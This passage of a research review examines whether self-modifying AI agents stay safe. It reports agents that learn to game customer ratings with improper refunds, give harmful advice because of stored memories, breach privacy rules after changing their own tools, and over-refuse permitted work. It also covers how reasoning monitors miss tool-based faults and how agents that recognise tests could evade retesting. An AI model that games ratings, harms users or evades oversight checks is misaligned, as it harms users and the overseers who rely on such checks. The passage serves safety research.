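The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the worst one. The memory result is also striking because the model's weights hadn't changed. However, the agent was compared with one that had no memory, so part of the drop might come from putting any long block of programming advice in front of the model, regardless of what the agent had learned.

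An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, when it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. In a related experiment, they wrote the past experiences themselves for 40 cases and gave them to seven leading models. The models acted against the interests of users or companies in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. In one case, an agent with a history of successfully reassuring people advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers chose these histories, the experiment shows how easily a bad history misleads a model but not how often an agent would acquire one.

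In one test, agents built on eight models each made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task where security mattered. On average they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, and the worst model, GPT-4o, did so in 76%. In another test, six models reviewed public software with malicious code hidden in it, and the best of them refused to adopt it only 7.28% of the time. These rates show that making or adopting tools is risky for agents, but they don't measure whether the agents were safer beforehand.

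Most of the repairs helped only a little. Instructing the memory agent to treat memories as references and decide independently cut the 71.8% figure to 51.4%. The workflow agent got a reminder about safety in the combining step. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A direct instruction to assess outside software before adopting it helped much more, raising one model's refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%, though the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious software.

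### The same agent without the changes

A decline in safe behaviour after self-modification could have other causes, since language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, therefore paired each self-modifying agent with one that stayed the same. Both acted as personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars and health records. The self-modifying agent first worked through ordinary tasks and could use that experience to update one part of itself, either its operating instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off updates and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

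The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Over 720 tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that did not modify themselves. But the self-modifying agents also failed on safety in 43.9% of the tests, and the others in none. In one case, an agent had built a tool that removed private details only on request. Changes to tools led to the most failures (55.8%), followed by changes to instructions (38.8%) and memory (37.1%).

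The contrast between 43.9% and zero is much too large to take at face value. The researchers first kept only tests that the unchanged agent passed. They then had a program rewrite each test up to five times, looking for versions that the self-modifying agent failed and the unchanged agent passed. This is a reasonable way to find failures to study, but it largely explains the zero. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the runs they found may not be representative.

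A fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the program tried. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%). The increase of eight percentage points is very unlikely to be chance, though even these tests came from a search for failures. Only the self-modifying agent failed on 514 of the tests, and only the unchanged one failed on 242, so a difference between a single pair of runs is weak evidence that self-modification was the cause. Das and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each failure came from an earlier update. This helps, but the same model, Kimi K2.5, did all the judging and was one of the three under test. Their design supports attributing failures to the process of self-modification as a whole, and they leave identifying the particular update responsible to future work.

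Das and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before an answer goes out. In 192 test cases with Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning may show no sign of it.

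### Why a known fault can stay in use

Finding a fault doesn't remove it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after a fault is found. The research group is different from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. In its October 2026 experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that must check permissions before it acts. The first program is always correct, and in most of the experiments the model tries to make it use fewer resources.

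Suppose a program checks with a server before every protected action. To save money, the editor changes it to remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service starts to let people delegate their permissions. If a manager withdraws a permission she delegated to her assistant, the assistant's access should end, but the assistant's token hasn't changed, so the edited program still allows the action. The original program would correctly block it because it checks every time.

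Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind into 72 runs after four rounds of editing, in which every accepted program had passed the full set of tests. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. A program could therefore pass every available test and still become unsafe with no further change to its code, because its environment had changed.

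What happened next depended on rules that have little to do with how good the editor is. One common rule is to keep the current program if nothing better turns up. If w is the program in use and g counts the rounds, then

w_g = the best candidate that passes the tests, if there is one; otherwise w_(g−1).

When the current program and all the proposed replacements fail, this rule leaves a program running that is known to be unsafe. Another common rule ranks the programs in the archive by the scores they got when they were new, so an unsafe program can stay on top because nobody has retested it. Zhang and colleagues compared these rules with safer ones in separate experiments.

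| Decision | Usual rule | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| How to rank the archive (48 runs) | By old scores: 22 unsafe | By scores on current tests: none unsafe |
| What to run if every candidate fails (14 cases) | The failed program: 14 unsafe | The original program: none unsafe |
| What to edit next (42 failed programs) | The failed program: 14 still unsafe | The original program: 1 still unsafe |

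In all 22 unsafe runs in the first row, the archive already contained a correct program. Some of these experiments used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating its archive, so this weakness concerns at least one real system. Retesting whichever program was about to run helped, but retesting only the parents of new programs left just as many unsafe programs in use.

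These are the most successful repairs in the three studies, and they cost surprisingly little. In a separate experiment over 12 rounds, two versions of the process ended with fully correct programs that were still more than 43% cheaper to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. One version tested every candidate fully from the start. The other went back to an earlier program when necessary, after checking that that program passed the current tests.

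The conditions were favourable, though, because the starting program was correct and someone had written tests that captured the new rule about permissions. Even so, 3 of the 48 runs with refreshed scores turned out to be unsafe on further tests that combined events in new ways. Going back to the original also fails when a new rule makes every earlier program wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing in that case until a new program passes. The editor also never changed, whereas in *Hyperagents* the part that writes the changes can change too.

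### Unsafe actions and changed goals

All three studies found that self-modification can make agents less safe, but their percentages aren't comparable because they measured different things. Shao and colleagues mostly counted refusals and harmful outputs; Das and colleagues counted breaches of safety rules, as judged by a language model; and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* counted actions taken without permission. None of these directly measures what an agent is trying to achieve.

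The program that kept an old permission had a bug and no goal of its own. The refund agent is harder to classify. Its goal may always have been high ratings, which it learned to get in a bad way, or granting refunds may have become a goal in itself. A tester could distinguish the two by showing the agent that refunds no longer raise its ratings and checking whether it still grants them.

In most of these experiments, the underlying model's weights also stayed the same. If the memory agent stops refusing harmful requests because of its stored strategies, deleting them restores the original agent exactly. Self-training is harder to undo unless people have kept a copy of the old weights. A model that trains on its own output might also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, although research on subliminal learning suggests that this is unreliable. A lasting change of goals therefore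 seems more likely when agents modify their weights, and these studies have the least evidence about how to repair such changes.

Retesting a program before it runs works well against a bug, because the bug occurs whether or not the program is being tested. Retesting would work less well against an agent that had acquired a different goal and could recognise a test. Scoring safety during the search, as AgentBreeder does, has the same limitation.

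### A test over hundreds of changes

To settle whether safe behaviour survives, researchers would have to follow many separate lines of self-modifying agents through hundreds of accepted changes. They would record the risk at each change,

h(n) = (lines that first fail at change n) / (lines that had not failed before change n).

If h(n) falls towards zero, agents that are still safe after the early changes will mostly stay safe. If it stays at 1%, 55% of lines of agents will fail within 80 changes and 98% within 400. If it rises, later changes are probably adding to damage from earlier ones. The existing results don't show which to expect, because the self-trained models declined gradually while the refund agent collapsed within about ten rounds.

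Each line would need an unchanged partner that faces the same tests several times, because single runs vary so much. At regular intervals, the researchers would copy the agent, switch off further changes, and put the copy in situations where different goals lead to different actions, such as mazes with blue exits and green crates. The results must never influence which agents the search keeps, or the search would select agents for passing the tests. Sheth and colleagues want safety benchmarks that change along with the agent, which would help uncover new kinds of failure. But some tests would have to stay the same throughout, or the researchers couldn't compare the agent after 300 changes with the agent after ten.

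The researchers should also divide the lines into three groups. In the first, they would select only for performance. In the second, they would add a safety score. In the third, they would retest every version before it runs and go back to an earlier one if it fails. In half of each group, the agent would change only its scaffold, and in the other half it would change its weights as well. Partway through, the researchers would change the rules of the environment, as in the permission experiments.

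Testing this would take a lot of computing. Even if all 38 lines in a group stayed safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench. At that speed, a single line of 400 accepted changes would take at least ten weeks, and longer if the search rejected some changes or followed other branches.
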